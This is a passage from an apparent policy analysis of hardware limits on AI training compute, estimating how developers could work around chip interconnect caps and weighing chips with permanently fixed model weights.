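They could also divide one copy of a model over several groups. For example, a developer could split V3's layers evenly among 16 groups of 16 H100s. Each group would hold about 42 billion parameters, which take up 670 GB of its 1,280 GB of memory. All the expert traffic would stay inside the group. Only activations and gradients would cross to neighbouring groups, at about 0.7 GB/s per GPU if training matched the speed of DeepSeek's run, whereas DeepSeek's GPUs sent more than 15 GB/s over InfiniBand on average.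 The 16 groups would form one pipeline, and eight such pipelines would contain as many chips as DeepSeek's cluster. The pipelines could use DiLoCo to synchronize their copies of the model.

Nobody seems to have trained a model of V3's size this way, and the details could be difficult. But the estimate suggests that a limit of a few gigabytes per second on traffic leaving each group of chips could not be relied on to prevent training, even if the groups were far smaller than a hundred chips. The limit would have to be low enough to stop pipeline traffic as well as exchanges between copies of the model.

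*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also raises the objection that a developer could split a training run into many smaller jobs that each obey the limit. DeepSeek already trains parts of its models separately. To make V4, it trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Each specialist was as large as the final model, so this wouldn't work on very small groups of chips, but the specialists didn't need to exchange data during training.

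Engineers have also done little work on whether owners could remove such limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the hardware mechanisms in policy proposals as "largely unexamined from an engineering perspective". A limit in a data centre's wiring is quick to install, but the owner can undo it by rewiring the building. If the limit is in the chip, the manufacturer has to protect every port, including the PCIe connection that the server uses for ordinary work.

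### Slowing a capability or leaving it out

Link caps of every kind make training slower or more expensive, but not impossible. The slowdown depends on the methods developers know, which have improved quickly. Software that sends a hundredth of the data weakens the cap's effect on every capped chip already in use, and the regulator can't lower the limit on chips it has already let a company sell.

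A manufacturer could instead prevent training by making a chip's weights impossible to change, since training has to update them after every step. A chip with a finished model's weights built permanently into its circuits could run that model but never update it. Connecting more of these chips, giving them faster links or using a method like DiLoCo wouldn't make training possible, so the links could be as fast as inference needs.

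The disadvantage is that each chip could run only one model. Leading developers replace their models within months, so buyers would have to replace the chips as well or accept an outdated model. They also couldn't correct faults in the weights. Such a chip would make more sense for a model that a company expects to use unchanged for years.

A chip with permanent weights could also still help train other models by generating training text or answers for them to imitate. A developer can also adapt a model by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. To prevent that, the manufacturer would have to make sure the chip couldn't add such weights from its ordinary memory.

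The manufacturer also cannot remove all of the chip's general arithmetic. In attention, the chip multiplies lists of numbers it has just computed, so it needs some circuits that can multiply any two matrices. An owner could try to use these circuits to train a different model whose weights are in ordinary memory. For texts of 4,096 tokens, these multiplications account for only about a tenth of V3's arithmetic, so the circuits could be small. Longer texts require more of them, so a chip designed for long texts would have more computing power that an owner could use for training.
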